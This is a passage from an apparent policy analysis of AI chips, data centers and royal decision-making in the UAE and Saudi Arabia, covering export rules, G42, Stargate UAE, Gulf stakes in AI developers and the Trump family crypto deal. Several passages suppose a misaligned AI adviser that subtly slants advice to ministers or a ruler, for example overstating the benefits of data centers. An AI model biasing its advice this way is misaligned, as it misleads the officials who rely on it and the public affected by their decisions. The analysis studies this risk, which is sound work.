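The seller must obtain information about the data center's customers and who controls them. If the data center won't provide enough information, BIS will presume the seller knew of the forbidden use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The rule can also apply to chips that are already installed. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says an operator that later starts renting them to such companies above the limit needs a new US authorization. But this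 rule would not stop the crown prince from having Humain Cloud give its chips to the Saudi interior ministry.

### How G42 gave up its Chinese suppliers

G42 shows how much pressure an outside power can put on a royal company. In its first few years, it worked with both American and Chinese suppliers. It used Huawei equipment and set up COVID-19 testing in 2020 with the Chinese genetics company BGI, and its investment fund held shares in Chinese companies, including ByteDance. In November 2023, The New York Times reported that American intelligence agencies feared G42 could pass advanced technology or Americans' genetic data to China. In January 2024, the chairman of the US House committee on China asked the Commerce Department to consider restricting exports to G42. The company denied the allegations behind the request.

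Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive, told the Financial Times in December 2023 that the company would phase out Chinese hardware because it could not keep working with both China and the United States. In February 2024, G42's investment fund said it had sold its stakes in Chinese companies.

Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, and Brad Smith joined G42's board as part of the deal. The companies also signed a binding security agreement, developed in consultation with the US and UAE governments. Smith told Reuters that Microsoft could seek financial penalties in a London arbitration court if G42 broke its commitments. Microsoft therefore doesn't have to rely on an Abu Dhabi court to enforce the terms against a company chaired by the ruler's brother. The full agreement is not public, so outsiders can't check whether it gives Microsoft any say over how G42 uses AI inside the government.

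In July 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that the CIA had sent Jonny Gannon, an officer with more than 20 years' service, to Abu Dhabi in 2023 to find out whether the US could trust G42. The Jerusalem Post's *Secret CIA mission reportedly boosted US-UAE AI cooperation* summarizes the account. Gannon worked under diplomatic cover at the US embassy and looked into G42's leaders, partners and security. He gradually became the person through whom Emirati officials learned what Washington wanted G42 to change.

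Outlook India, citing the Journal, reports that Alan Estevez, then the Commerce official in charge of export controls, toured G42's headquarters, met Tahnoon's chief of staff and came away satisfied. It also reports that Gannon and Tahnoon had been in close contact for more than six months when they flew to Washington together on a private plane in June 2024. The story rests on one newspaper's investigation, and intelligence agencies rarely confirm such accounts. But it is consistent with the changes at G42 and the Microsoft deal, which are public.

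If the report is accurate, a foreign intelligence officer gained regular access to Tahnoon, the UAE's national security adviser, and helped redirect the country's main AI company within about a year. Tahnoon wanted American chips, and Gannon could tell him how to get them. Gannon's advice also came with a large reward. Tahnoon presumably understood that the advice served Washington, and as far as anyone knows, he was still making his own decisions. An AI adviser could gain influence in a similar way, by being useful for something the prince already wants, but the prince would find its aims much harder to guess than an American diplomat's.

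### Who runs the machines at Stargate UAE

When OpenAI announced Stargate UAE in May 2025, it said G42 would build the cluster and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said American companies would also run the data centers on the wider campus. The partners have not published a detailed division of work. In similar projects, the operator controls the servers, software and user accounts, while the landlord looks after the building, electricity and cooling. The landlord at Stargate UAE is Khazna, which belongs to G42.

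A ruler could send police to seize such a site, but he would not automatically get a working copy of OpenAI's models. To run a model in Abu Dhabi, OpenAI must load the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, into the memory of chips there. OpenAI can keep the weights encrypted on disk, and recent Nvidia chips can protect data even while processing it. If the ruler took the site without the encryption keys, he could not read the weights, but he could use the chips to run an openly released model.

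OpenAI could also keep the weights in the United States and send each question there. Users in Abu Dhabi would notice little except a short delay. OpenAI has not said publicly which of its models it will store at Stargate UAE or who will control access to them.

A US rule from January 2025 would have required licenses to export the weights of the most capable closed models, meaning those whose weights had not been released. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the November 2026 rule formally removed most of the 2025 rule, including the control on weights. Other export rules may still apply in some cases, but where to keep the weights is now mainly the developer's choice.

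### Could a developer cut off a government?

A developer that runs its model on its own servers can cut off a customer in minutes by closing the account. It has less power over a model that runs on government machines, and none over a copy of an openly released model. The UAE's plan to run at least 90 percent of its government AI agents on secure government infrastructure could therefore reduce developers' control, depending on who manages that infrastructure. A ruler has good reason to want this, since it would make it harder for a foreign company to stop his Cabinet's work.

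In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's defense ministry, after The Guardian reported that the unit stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. The Guardian also reported that the unit had moved the recordings elsewhere before Microsoft disabled the services. The case shows that a large supplier may act against the government of a close US ally. But Microsoft acted because journalists had found out what the unit was doing, and reporters would find it much harder to learn what a Gulf security service does with its computers.

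Whether OpenAI could cut off Abu Dhabi's government as easily depends on unpublished contracts. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, reports that the company signed agreements there in November with government bodies, state investors and energy companies. Regional funds were also reportedly discussing investing in its next funding round, of $20 billion to $30 billion. Their investment would give OpenAI a reason to avoid a quarrel.

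A capture might give the developer nothing to object to. Suppose the model slightly overstates the benefits of new data centers whenever a minister asks. No minister has broken OpenAI's terms of use, and nothing in the account looks unusual. OpenAI would have to find the fault in its own tests, as it did with GPT-6.1 Astra, and correct the model for all its customers. A government that used the model through OpenAI's servers would receive the correction at once, while a ministry with its own copy would keep the fault until someone there installed a new version.

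The US government can't switch off chips it has already allowed to be exported if, as Nvidia said in August 2025, they contain no kill switches or back doors. A ban on further exports would stop a country's data centers from growing, and they would slowly lose capacity as parts failed, but the installed chips would keep working for years.

An adviser to a government needs very few of them. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. Nvidia's B300 chip has 288 gigabytes of memory, so

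$$\frac{1{,}000\ \text{GB}}{288\ \text{GB per chip}} \approx 3.5$$

and four chips can hold the model. In practice it needs extra memory for the conversations it is having, but a standard server with eight chips could hold both. Humain's approval for 35,000 chips would be enough for more than 4,000 such servers. Export limits can keep a Gulf state from training a frontier model, but they can't realistically keep a ruler from running an AI adviser.

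### War and the data centers

Iran and its allies have shown that an enemy can also interrupt the Gulf's computing. Soon after the war began, Iranian drones hit Amazon data centers in Bahrain and the UAE, according to El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* ("Why not even war is slowing the rise of artificial intelligence"). An executive at a state AI company told the newspaper that work on Stargate UAE "never stopped." No reliable report describes damage to the Stargate site.

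The attacks have affected plans more clearly than buildings. Stan (2026) writes in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* that the UAE has decided to move to smaller, hardened sites, but the Reuters report she relied on said the authorities were still reconsidering the plan.

Dispersal would not reduce the amount of computing the UAE should expect to lose, but it would make a total loss much less likely. Suppose an enemy has a 10 percent chance of disabling any given site in a war. With everything in one place, the UAE has a 10 percent chance of losing it all. With five equal sites and independent attacks, the chance of losing at least one rises to

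$$1 - 0.9^5 \approx 0.41$$

while the chance of losing all five falls to one in 100,000. The expected loss is 10 percent of capacity in both cases. A large coordinated attack would break the assumption of independence, so one in 100,000 is too optimistic. Splitting the campus would not loosen American controls either, because the November rule treats linked data centers as one when it measures the computing they provide to restricted customers.

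The worst recent attack in Saudi Arabia came on October 10, 2026, when the Houthis, the Iran-aligned movement that controls much of Yemen, struck King Khalid International Airport in Riyadh. The National reports that they killed at least 13 people and injured more than 300. The government postponed its main investment conference, where Humain's chief executive was due to speak, from the end of that month to the following year. Humain and Nvidia still announced their 84 MW plan days after the attack, at a conference in Berlin. No report has linked the attack to damage at a data center.

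Humain is building in Riyadh, among other cities, so the danger there is real. Oxagon, on the Red Sea coast, may be within range of the Houthis, who have hit the Israeli port of Eilat, which is farther from Yemen. Foreign customers who can choose where to rent computing will probably want a discount, a guarantee or a second site elsewhere.

War also ties the chip supply more closely to the military alliance with the US. Hindustan Times reports that the UAE carried out dozens of airstrikes against Iran and intercepted hundreds of missiles before it received its new export status. BIS cited the country's help against Iran as one reason for the new status. A ruler who depends on Washington for both air defense and chips would find it hard to ignore an American objection. But he could also win a favorable chip decision by giving military support, and export officials can't judge from that support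 how safely he uses AI.

### A limit on the ruler or another dependence?

Foreign control would restrain a ruler most if he wanted something very large or connected to China. If an AI adviser convinced Mohammed bin Salman that Humain should train a frontier model with a million chips, he would need American licenses for nearly all of them. Officials in Washington would have time to ask why he wanted the chips, while no body in Riyadh has comparable power to make him wait.

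Washington may have little interest in using this power against a plan that is merely wasteful. Its published conditions are meant to keep American technology away from China, and its officials also want foreign governments to build on American products. Soliman (2026) argues in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* that clear security standards encourage emerging markets to choose American technology over Chinese. G42 (2026) reported that David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, had praised the UAE as a partner that could deploy AI on American technology at a very large scale. If an adviser biased toward data centers persuaded Tahnoon to double his order, Nvidia would sell more chips, the administration would have a success to announce, and an American official could approve the order without asking whether the UAE needed it.

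Threats to withhold chips are also weaker if the buyer can turn to China. According to the Jerusalem Post, supporters of the G42 deal argued that exclusion would push Abu Dhabi toward Beijing. G42 has removed its Chinese equipment and would find it expensive to return to Chinese equipment now, but a ruler who wanted only an AI adviser could download a Chinese model in an afternoon.

In Washington, too, a few officials make the decisions. Under the July rule, the commerce secretary decides whether to add a company to the UAE list after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. BIS (2026) stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the November rule, which took effect three days after its release. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) explains that the public can comment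 on such "interim final" rules only after they take effect. This speed would help in an emergency, but it also means a few officials could loosen the controls as quickly as they tightened them.

Unlike the Gulf states, the US has people outside that circle who can object. Members of Congress publicly questioned the exports to G42, and an American newspaper revealed the CIA's involvement and reported that a company linked to Tahnoon had bought a stake in the Trump family's cryptocurrency business. Companies can challenge some government decisions in court. Mistakes in American chip policy are therefore more likely to become public than mistakes at Humain. But most of these critics worry about China or corruption, and few of them would notice a ruler following poor advice.

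Dependence on American companies is harder to defend if the model is misaligned. The company that trained the model is best able to correct it, but may not know that anything is wrong. If US officials consult the same model about an export license, they could share the ruler's mistake, just as two princes with one AI adviser would. Washington is a more useful check when its officials judge a request on separate evidence, such as inspections and their own estimates of what the data centers are for.

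G42, Tahnoon's main AI company, will again need a license for each shipment of advanced chips unless BIS extends the company's approval before April 6, 2027. That deadline is the first scheduled test of American control over G42. BIS could use the renewal to ask how G42 tests the AI systems it sells to the UAE's government, though the July rule's criteria cover only national security, foreign policy, and a company's ability and record in complying with export controls.

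## Royal ties to AI developers and to Washington

Some of the people best placed to refuse a Gulf royal also do business with him. Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX, which owns shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. He also chairs G42, which is building OpenAI's data centers in Abu Dhabi and has joined OpenAI in a deal with the state oil company. According to press reports, an investment company he backs agreed in January 2025 to buy 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency business that President Trump's family controls. Saudi Arabia has fewer such ties, and the main one is between Humain and xAI.

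### What MGX and Humain own

MGX invested in four funding rounds in the first five months of 2026. NDTV's *OpenAI, Anthropic Backer Raises $49 Billion AI Fund* lists them as xAI's $20 billion round in January, Anthropic's $30 billion in February, OpenAI's $122 billion in March and Anthropic's $65 billion in May. The rounds totaled $237 billion, equal to more than half of the $416.6 billion that AI companies had raised that year by the time MGX closed its fund. MGX contributed far less, since it plans to spend only about $10 billion a year.

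Its Anthropic stake is the easiest to estimate, because Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on November 19, 2026. Varghese (2026), in *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*, relays Bloomberg reports that MGX bought more shares in the offering and had an unrealized gain of about $20 billion at the closing price of $97.17. The stake must be worth more than the gain on it, so MGX holds at least

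$$\frac{\$20\ \text{billion}}{\$97.17\ \text{per share}} \approx 206\ \text{million shares}$$

Anthropic was worth around $1.5 trillion at the offer price of $83, which implies about 18 billion shares. MGX therefore owns at least 1.1 percent of the company, but its exact stake depends on the prices it paid. Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC paid a little over $4.5 billion for shares worth about $15 billion at the offer price, according to Chong in *‘IPO and beyond’*. If MGX paid similar prices on average, its stake was worth about $27 billion at the close, or 1.5 percent of the company.

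Humain's one large stake began as a $3 billion investment in xAI, which it announced in February 2026 (HUMAIN, 2026). It invested shortly before SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, bought xAI, and described itself as a "significant minority shareholder" in xAI. Its holding became SpaceX shares, about 0.24 percent of the merged company according to a Bloomberg estimate cited in ServerNews' *Humain из Саудовской Аравии инвестировала $3 млрд в стартап xAI Илона Маска* ("Saudi Arabia's Humain invested $3 billion in Elon Musk's startup xAI"). It is unclear whether Humain has kept all the shares since SpaceX went public.

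The $3 billion is a tiny part of SpaceX but a large sum for Humain. It is more than either the cash Aramco is paying for 49 percent of Humain or the value of Humain's 250 MW building contract with MIS.

The PIF's interest in xAI is mostly indirect, through its 51 percent stake in Humain. The fund also owns about 17 percent of Kingdom Holding, Prince Alwaleed bin Talal's investment company, which invested in xAI in 2024. Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) compares the Gulf funds' holdings and lists no Saudi stake in OpenAI or Anthropic.

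Observer's *Humain CEO Tareq Amin Injects $3B Into Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026) describes a November 2025 plan for Humain to host xAI in a 500 MW data center in Saudi Arabia, xAI's first outside the United States, and to distribute xAI's Grok models across the kingdom. At the power per chip in Humain's latest Nvidia plan, 500 MW would run about 160,000 chips, more than four times the number the US approved for Humain in 2025.

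The shares give the Gulf investors little formal control. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, Anthropic's seven founders together hold 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, and a separate trust elects and removes a majority of the board. Ordinary shareholders split the other 49.9 percent, so a 1.5 percent stake carries somewhat less than 1 percent of the votes.

| Developer | Gulf shareholder | What is public about the amount | Who controls the company |
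|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | MGX | Six investments, including the $122 billion round; MGX's share unpublished | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints the board |
| Anthropic | MGX | Paper gain of about $20 billion in November 2026 | The founders have most votes; a trust elects most directors |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | MGX | Joined the $20 billion round; its share unpublished | Elon Musk |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | Humain | $3 billion, or about 0.24 percent of SpaceX at the merger | Elon Musk |

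No published account of these deals mentions a board seat or a right to inside information for MGX or Humain. Investment contracts are usually private, so either company could have undisclosed rights.

### Why Anthropic took Gulf money

A shareholder with few votes can still influence a company that hopes he will invest again. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expressed this worry in a July 2025 Slack message in which he told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. WIRED's *Leaked Memo Anthropic CEO Says the Company Will Pursue Gulf State Investments* made the message public.

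Amodei's main reason was money. He thought the region had $100 billion or more to invest, and that without that money Anthropic would find it much harder to keep its models as capable as its rivals'. He also argued that Anthropic had failed to stop other developers from planning large data centers in the Gulf, and would be at a disadvantage if it alone refused Gulf money.

But he wrote that the investment would probably enrich "dictators," which he called "a real downside." He expected critics to accuse Anthropic of hypocrisy. He also feared that the implied promise of money in later rounds would give investors soft power, making it harder for Anthropic to refuse their other requests. He proposed accepting purely financial investments and refusing if an investor asked for more. He still opposed building large training clusters in the region, because he thought authoritarian governments could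 use control of AI's supply chain to gain military power or leverage over democracies.

The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* compares the memo with Amodei's earlier statement that democracies need "to set the terms" on which powerful AI arrives. Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI* recalls that Anthropic turned down Saudi money in 2024 on national security grounds. But that same year, a company belonging to Mubadala, the Abu Dhabi wealth fund, bought about $500 million worth of Anthropic shares from the bankrupt crypto exchange FTX.

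Amodei's distinction between owning shares and controlling data centers is reasonable. A ruler can seize a data center in his own country, but owning 1 percent of a developer doesn't let him seize its model in California. The distinction does little to address investors' soft power, against which Amodei's only safeguard was his own determination to say no.

There is some evidence that Anthropic did not have to change its views to get the money. It publicly defended strict limits on chip exports in 2025, annoying Nvidia and Microsoft, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi's MGX touts participation in Anthropic's $65bn Series H funding* (2026). Abu Dhabi wanted those limits loosened, yet MGX helped lead Anthropic's funding round the following February. This is only modest reassurance, because private requests would leave no public trace. Anthropic has since raised about $81 billion in its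 public offering, which should make any single fund's promise of future money less important.

### OpenAI's work for ADNOC

OpenAI has worked more extensively than Anthropic inside Abu Dhabi's state bodies. On November 2, 2026, ADNOC, the state oil company, signed a multi-year agreement with OpenAI and G42, with Crown Prince Khaled and Sam Altman present. It was one of four that OpenAI made with Abu Dhabi organizations, according to The National's *Adnoc signs agreement with OpenAI and G42 to deploy Frontier AI* (2026).

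ADNOC will use Frontier, OpenAI's platform for coordinating AI agents across a company. Gulf News' *ADNOC tasks OpenAI agents with valuing every oil barrel* describes two initial uses. In the first, OpenAI's models will help plan how to develop whole oil fields, using decades of data from thousands of wells. ADNOC now studies the rock, the surface equipment and the economics in turn. The new system is meant to combine these studies into one decision and prepare complex plans in hours rather than months. In the second, agents will continuously forecast oil supply, demand, prices and profit margins, and value each barrel while it is still underground.

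According to The Tribune's *ADNOC signs landmark partnership with OpenAI and G42*, ADNOC said its experts would "retain oversight of consequential decisions," but it did not define which decisions are consequential. The models will run on computers in the UAE. Entrepreneur Middle East's *ADNOC Makes AI History With OpenAI and G42 Partnership* (2026) reports that the agreement also covers cybersecurity, joint development of AI products and staff training. More than 40,000 ADNOC employees already have ChatGPT Enterprise.

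Combining the studies could well produce better plans, because the best place to drill depends partly on where the pipes are. But it also removes some chances to catch mistakes. An economist who receives a finished geological study can ask why its oil estimate is so high. If one system produces the geology and the economics together, an engineer has to find the error in a plan that already looks consistent, and colleagues may expect him to do it within hours.

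ADNOC can test the system's advice by comparing a new well's output with the model's prediction, and the price buyers pay with the forecast. The Cabinet AI Advisor will seldom get such clear results for a change in school policy. Over the life of a field, though, ADNOC may commit billions of dollars before it discovers that a plan was wrong.

Another of the four agreements, Mubadala's, matters more for the circle around Tahnoon. Mubadala, OpenAI and Inception42, a G42 company, agreed to use AI to analyze investments, find opportunities and assess risk. Mubadala co-founded MGX, which owns part of OpenAI, so OpenAI's models may help Mubadala judge AI investments while it has an interest in OpenAI's success. The announcement doesn't say whether analysts will use the models to assess OpenAI or its competitors.

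MGX also uses AI itself. WAM's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX's first board meeting of 2026* (2026) reports that the board reviewed MaGiX, an in-house platform on which MGX builds "super agents" to improve its investment results. WAM does not name the underlying models. AI advice could plausibly affect Tahnoon's decisions through this platform, because he chairs the board that approves MGX's strategy. A bias in that advice toward AI companies would be hard to notice while their shares are rising.

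The two remaining agreements tie OpenAI to the wider government. Inception42 and OpenAI will work together for five years to spread AI use in government, business and education. Abu Dhabi's government and OpenAI are also converting some regulations into a form that AI systems can apply to permits, starting with food imports. The National reports that officials will remain responsible for final decisions.

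### A stake in the Trump family's crypto company

Tahnoon's best-known tie to Washington is the reported purchase of 49 percent of World Liberty Financial. The Trump family founded the company in 2024 with several partners, including the family of Steve Witkoff, now a US special envoy. Mother Jones' *Why Trump’s Crypto Empire Is in Chaos* (2026) notes that the Trumps kept control after selling the stake. The company sells its own digital tokens and issues USD1, a stablecoin meant to always be worth one dollar.

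Aryam Investment 1, an Abu Dhabi company that Tahnoon backs, made the purchase for $500 million. The Wall Street Journal revealed it at the end of January 2026. IBTimes UK's *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions* (2026) gives the signing date as January 16, 2025, four days before Trump's second inauguration.

According to the Journal, Eric Trump, the president's son, signed for the company. The buyer paid half the price up front, of which $187 million went to Trump family companies and at least $31 million to companies connected with the Witkoffs. Two executives of G42, the UAE's main buyer of American chips, joined World Liberty's board. If that is right, they helped direct a business that was earning money for the US president.

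Trump's financial disclosure for 2025 partly supports the account. IBTimes UK, citing Reuters, reports that his companies received nearly $800 million from World Liberty, an amount he shared with relatives, and that more than $250 million of it came from selling interests in the business. These figures are consistent with a large sale that year but don't alone confirm how the buyer divided its payments.

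MGX also did business with World Liberty, which announced in May 2025 that MGX would use the USD1 stablecoin for a $2 billion investment in Binance, the largest crypto exchange. The issuer of a stablecoin keeps the dollars that customers pay for it and can earn interest on them. At 4 percent, $2 billion would earn about $80 million a year for as long as the tokens stayed in circulation.

The same month, Trump visited Abu Dhabi, and the two governments announced the framework for much larger chip sales to the UAE. The table lists the private deals alongside the government's decisions.

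| Date | World Liberty | US government |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Aryam signs for 49 percent | Trump takes office |
| May 2025 | Company announces MGX's use of USD1 | US and UAE announce the chip framework |
| November 2025 | No known new deal with Tahnoon | G42 and Humain get approval for up to 35,000 chips each |
| July 2026 | No known new deal with Tahnoon | G42 and other listed buyers in the UAE no longer need licenses |

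World Liberty's spokesman, David Wachsman, said neither Trump nor Steve Witkoff had any part in the transaction, and called claims of a link to chip policy "100% false." The White House has denied a conflict of interest. Trump told reporters in February 2026 that he didn't know about the investment and that his sons handled such matters.

### Inquiries and lawsuits

Members of Congress have asked questions but have had little power to compel answers, because a committee normally needs the support of its majority to issue a subpoena. In February 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote to World Liberty asking for documents about the sale. Another Democrat, James Walkinshaw, raised the sale again on November 25 and said subpoenas and sworn interviews could reveal more.

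On October 22, J. Benjamin Greenberg sued Trump and World Liberty on behalf of Circle, which issues a competing stablecoin. Greenberg is a shareholder and former employee of Circle. *Trump Crypto Lawsuit Targets $2B in UAE Deals* (Henderson, 2026) reports that he accuses them of "corruptly profiting" from the UAE-linked deals, and that World Liberty says it follows all US laws. Circle said it had not authorized the suit or taken part in it.

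Greenberg relies on the Constitution's Foreign Emoluments Clause, which forbids federal officeholders from accepting payments from a foreign state without Congress's consent. He would probably have to show that Aryam's money counts as a payment from the UAE. This is difficult because Tahnoon is both a private investor and national security adviser, and under personal rule a prince's money is hard to separate from the state's. American courts have little precedent on the clause. The emoluments cases from Trump's first term ended when he left office in 2021, without a Supreme Court ruling on what it covers.

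In a separate dispute that has little to do with chips, the crypto investor Justin Sun sued World Liberty in April 2026 for freezing his tokens. The company's chief executive called his claims "entirely meritless," according to CBS News' *Crypto billionaire Justin Sun sues Trump family's World Liberty Financial, alleging fraud*. *Justin Sun seeks sanctions against World Liberty Financial over UAE disclosure* (Roy, 2026) reports that in November Sun asked the court to penalize the company for having withheld disclosure of its UAE citizenship for months. US federal courts sometimes need to know the citizenship of a company's owners to decide whether they can hear a case. The disclosure therefore suggests that World Liberty has an Emirati owner, but it doesn't show what that owner paid or why.

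The connection may also be growing. CoinGape's *Is Abu Dhabi’s Sheikh Tahnoon Taking a 49% Stake in Donald Trump’s* (2026) relayed a report in August that investors linked to Tahnoon hold 49 percent of the company through which World Liberty plans to open a bank. The crypto press is not a strong source for this, but if the report is accurate, a federal regulator appointed by the president would decide on a bank that Tahnoon and the president's family co-own.

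### Did the stake buy the chips?

Tahnoon's investment vehicle reportedly agreed to pay the Trump family just before Trump gained power over chip exports, and G42 wanted more chips than the Biden administration had allowed. The deal created a serious conflict of interest whether or not it affected export policy, because Trump could make a decision worth billions of dollars to a man who had just agreed to pay his family.

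The timing of the USD1 deal and the chip framework doesn't show that anyone traded one for the other. The New York Times examined both in September 2025 and reported no evidence that either side had explicitly offered such an exchange. The administration had other reasons to approve the chip sales. It wanted foreign countries to build on American technology, it had dropped the Biden-era chip rule for all buyers, and the UAE had promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years.

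Saudi Arabia's Humain received the same approval as G42 in November 2025, although no Saudi royal is known to have bought into World Liberty. This suggests that G42 could have received its chips without the World Liberty purchase. The comparison is imperfect because the PIF had invested $2 billion in 2021 with Affinity Partners, the firm of Trump's son-in-law, Jared Kushner. Only the UAE received the more generous status of July 2026, which the US tied partly to the UAE's help against Iran.

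A short calculation shows how little the timing proves. Suppose someone thinks there was a 30 percent chance that the payment would influence chip policy. Suppose also that the US would have approved the chips with 90 percent probability if it did, and 60 percent if it didn't. After the approval, the chance that the payment had influence becomes

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.9}{0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.6} \approx 0.39$$

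These numbers are invented, but they show that an approval that was likely anyway should change one's opinion only slightly. Messages between the people involved would be much better evidence, as would records of the White House overruling officials who objected to the exports.

The purchase could also have affected policy without any bargain. An export official who doubted G42's security would have had reason to keep quiet if he knew that its chairman was a business partner of the president's family. The sale was secret for a year, which limits how much this effect can explain about the decisions of 2025. The effect could have been stronger by July 2026, when the sale was public knowledge.

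### How influence over one royal could spread

Personal deals can move quickly when the person who wants one can also approve it. The PIF's investment in Kushner's firm is the best Saudi example. The New York Times reported in 2022 that the PIF's screening panel had objected to the firm's inexperience and high fees. Days after the panel objected, the full board, chaired by Mohammed bin Salman, approved the $2 billion investment.

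Tahnoon could act almost as fast in several places at once. Suppose an AI system at MGX overestimates future demand for AI because it learned from years of enthusiastic forecasts. He might have MGX put more money into OpenAI and Anthropic, order more data centers from G42, and ask Washington for the chips to fill them. Each step needs someone else's agreement, but the people he asked would gain by agreeing and would have little reason to question the forecast. Tahnoon would sincerely believe the mistaken forecast and pass it on to two governments, without anyone needing to bribe or deceive them.

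An AI adviser could also damage Tahnoon's relationship with an AI developer. If it wrongly warned him that the developer was hiding a security flaw, he could sell MGX's shares in the company, delay a data center and complain to the White House within a week. The developer could lose an investor and its data center landlord because of one bad analysis.

The same connections let others reach Tahnoon, as the CIA officer Jonny Gannon reportedly did. An OpenAI executive can bring up a data center, a share sale and an ADNOC contract in one visit to Abu Dhabi.

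These routes have limits. MGX supplies only a small part of the money in each round, so developers can ignore it if other investors are willing. Its fund includes money from outside institutions, which will compare its returns with those of other funds. The developers' boards can refuse an offer with bad conditions. In Washington, Congress and the intelligence agencies would resist any chip request that seemed to help China, no matter who made it.

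State ownership of AI shares isn't unusual. Singapore's GIC, chaired by former prime minister Lee Hsien Loong, became one of Anthropic's largest investors. But Tahnoon, unlike Lee, also chairs his country's leading AI company and advises its president on national security, so one mistaken belief can affect investment, construction and diplomacy together.

### The case for close ties

Developers and Gulf officials argue that these ties make AI safer as well as better funded. When MGX joined Anthropic's $65 billion round, it said it was glad to support "continued investment in safety and interpretability research." Interpretability researchers try to work out how a model reaches its answers, which could help developers detect hidden aims. MGX's money may pay for some of this work, but MGX listed it alongside computing capacity and product growth, and mentioned no condition on how much Anthropic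 must spend on safety.

Altman said the UAE's ambitions rest on "a shared commitment to safety, accessibility and responsible innovation." At the ADNOC signing, Mansoor Al Mansoori, who heads G42's international business, spoke of exporting intelligence "responsibly." Both have an interest in presenting the deals this way, and neither described a safety rule that the agreement imposes.

There is better evidence that close ties can lead to security commitments. G42 gave up its Chinese suppliers and accepted a binding security agreement with Microsoft. American companies would have had much less influence over G42 if they had refused to work with it. However, the known terms are about keeping American technology away from China and include no way to detect a misaligned model.

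The argument for accepting Gulf investment depends on what the developer would do without it. If a cautious developer falls behind because it refuses the money, the most capable models may come from companies that take fewer precautions. Amodei's memo partly relies on this argument. But every developer can make the same argument for itself, and if all of them do, the Gulf funds can choose the one that sets the fewest conditions.

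Shared ownership also gives Abu Dhabi a reason to remain an American ally. If it quarreled with Washington, it could lose access to chips, and the US government could freeze its tens of billions of dollars of investments in American AI companies. Those risks are a reason not to turn suddenly toward China, even for a ruler whom an adviser had persuaded to consider it. The investments also give the UAE's leaders a financial reason to play down bad news about American models, since a serious safety failure at one developer could lower the value of all three of MGX's holdings.

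MGX could use its position to ask OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI for their results on the same tests for deception, then compare them to learn more about the models its government relies on. Now that Anthropic is a listed company, US securities rules restrict what it can tell one investor privately, but it could publish the results. ADNOC could take a more practical step and require OpenAI to test each new model on old oil fields whose output is already known. In their public statements, the parties have promised staff training and joint development but have not mentioned such a test.

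## What could stop or reverse a bad decision

Foreign business partners rarely have a say in a war, an arrest or a new way of advising the Cabinet. To reverse such a decision, someone has to notice the mistake, the ruler has to give way, and officials have to undo what they have done. The 2015 intervention in Yemen and the 2017 blockade of Qatar show how long this can take. Neither involved an AI adviser, so they are evidence of how the two courts correct themselves, not of how well AI persuades.

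### Seven years in Yemen

The Houthis seized Yemen's capital, Sanaa, in late 2014 and drove out the government of President Abd-Rabbu Mansour Hadi. On March 26, 2015, a Saudi-led coalition that included the UAE began bombing them. *Saudi-led Coalition*, a profile by the conflict-data organization ACLED, states that Mohammed bin Salman "single-handedly orchestrated" the intervention and convinced his father, the king, to act. John Sawers, a former head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, also called it Mohammed bin Salman's decision and said the king "was carried along with it," according to Middle East Eye.

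Saad al-Jabri, a former Saudi intelligence official in exile, says Prince Mohammed forged the king's signature on the decree that allowed ground operations, according to ABC News' *Former Saudi official alleges Prince Mohammed forged king's signature*. He gave no supporting evidence, and the kingdom calls him discredited.

When Mohammed bin Salman, then defense minister, launched the war against the Houthis in March 2015, other princes still ran two of the three main security services. Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Rise of Saudi prince shatters decades of royal tradition*, a reprint of a 2016 New York Times investigation, reports that the princes running all three agreed the kingdom had to respond to the Houthis, but that Mohammed bin Salman went to war without fully coordinating with the other two. According to a senior National Guard officer, the Guard's commander, Mutaib bin Abdullah, was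 out of the country and did not know about the first strikes. The Carnegie Endowment describes an older system that needed consensus, or something close to it, on important issues. More than two years before the arrests at the Ritz-Carlton, a defense minister with his father's backing could already start a war without it.

Critics of the war in Yemen spoke up fairly soon. In August 2015, *Yemen Conflict and Arab Uprising*, a commentary from the Singapore research school RSIS, reported that some princes in the ruling family worried the Houthis would keep threatening Saudi border towns even if the coalition pushed them back to their home region. That December, according to PBS, Germany's foreign intelligence service warned of "an impulsive policy of intervention." The German government, which valued its relations with Riyadh, publicly disowned the warning.

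The coalition kept fighting for years after that. The United States stopped refueling coalition aircraft in late 2018 and ended its support for offensive operations in February 2021. The UAE withdrew most of its troops in 2019, and that September drones and missiles briefly cut Saudi oil output by about half. A truce took effect on April 2, 2022, just over seven years after the first strikes. By then more than 150,000 people had died, and the Houthis were still in Sanaa.

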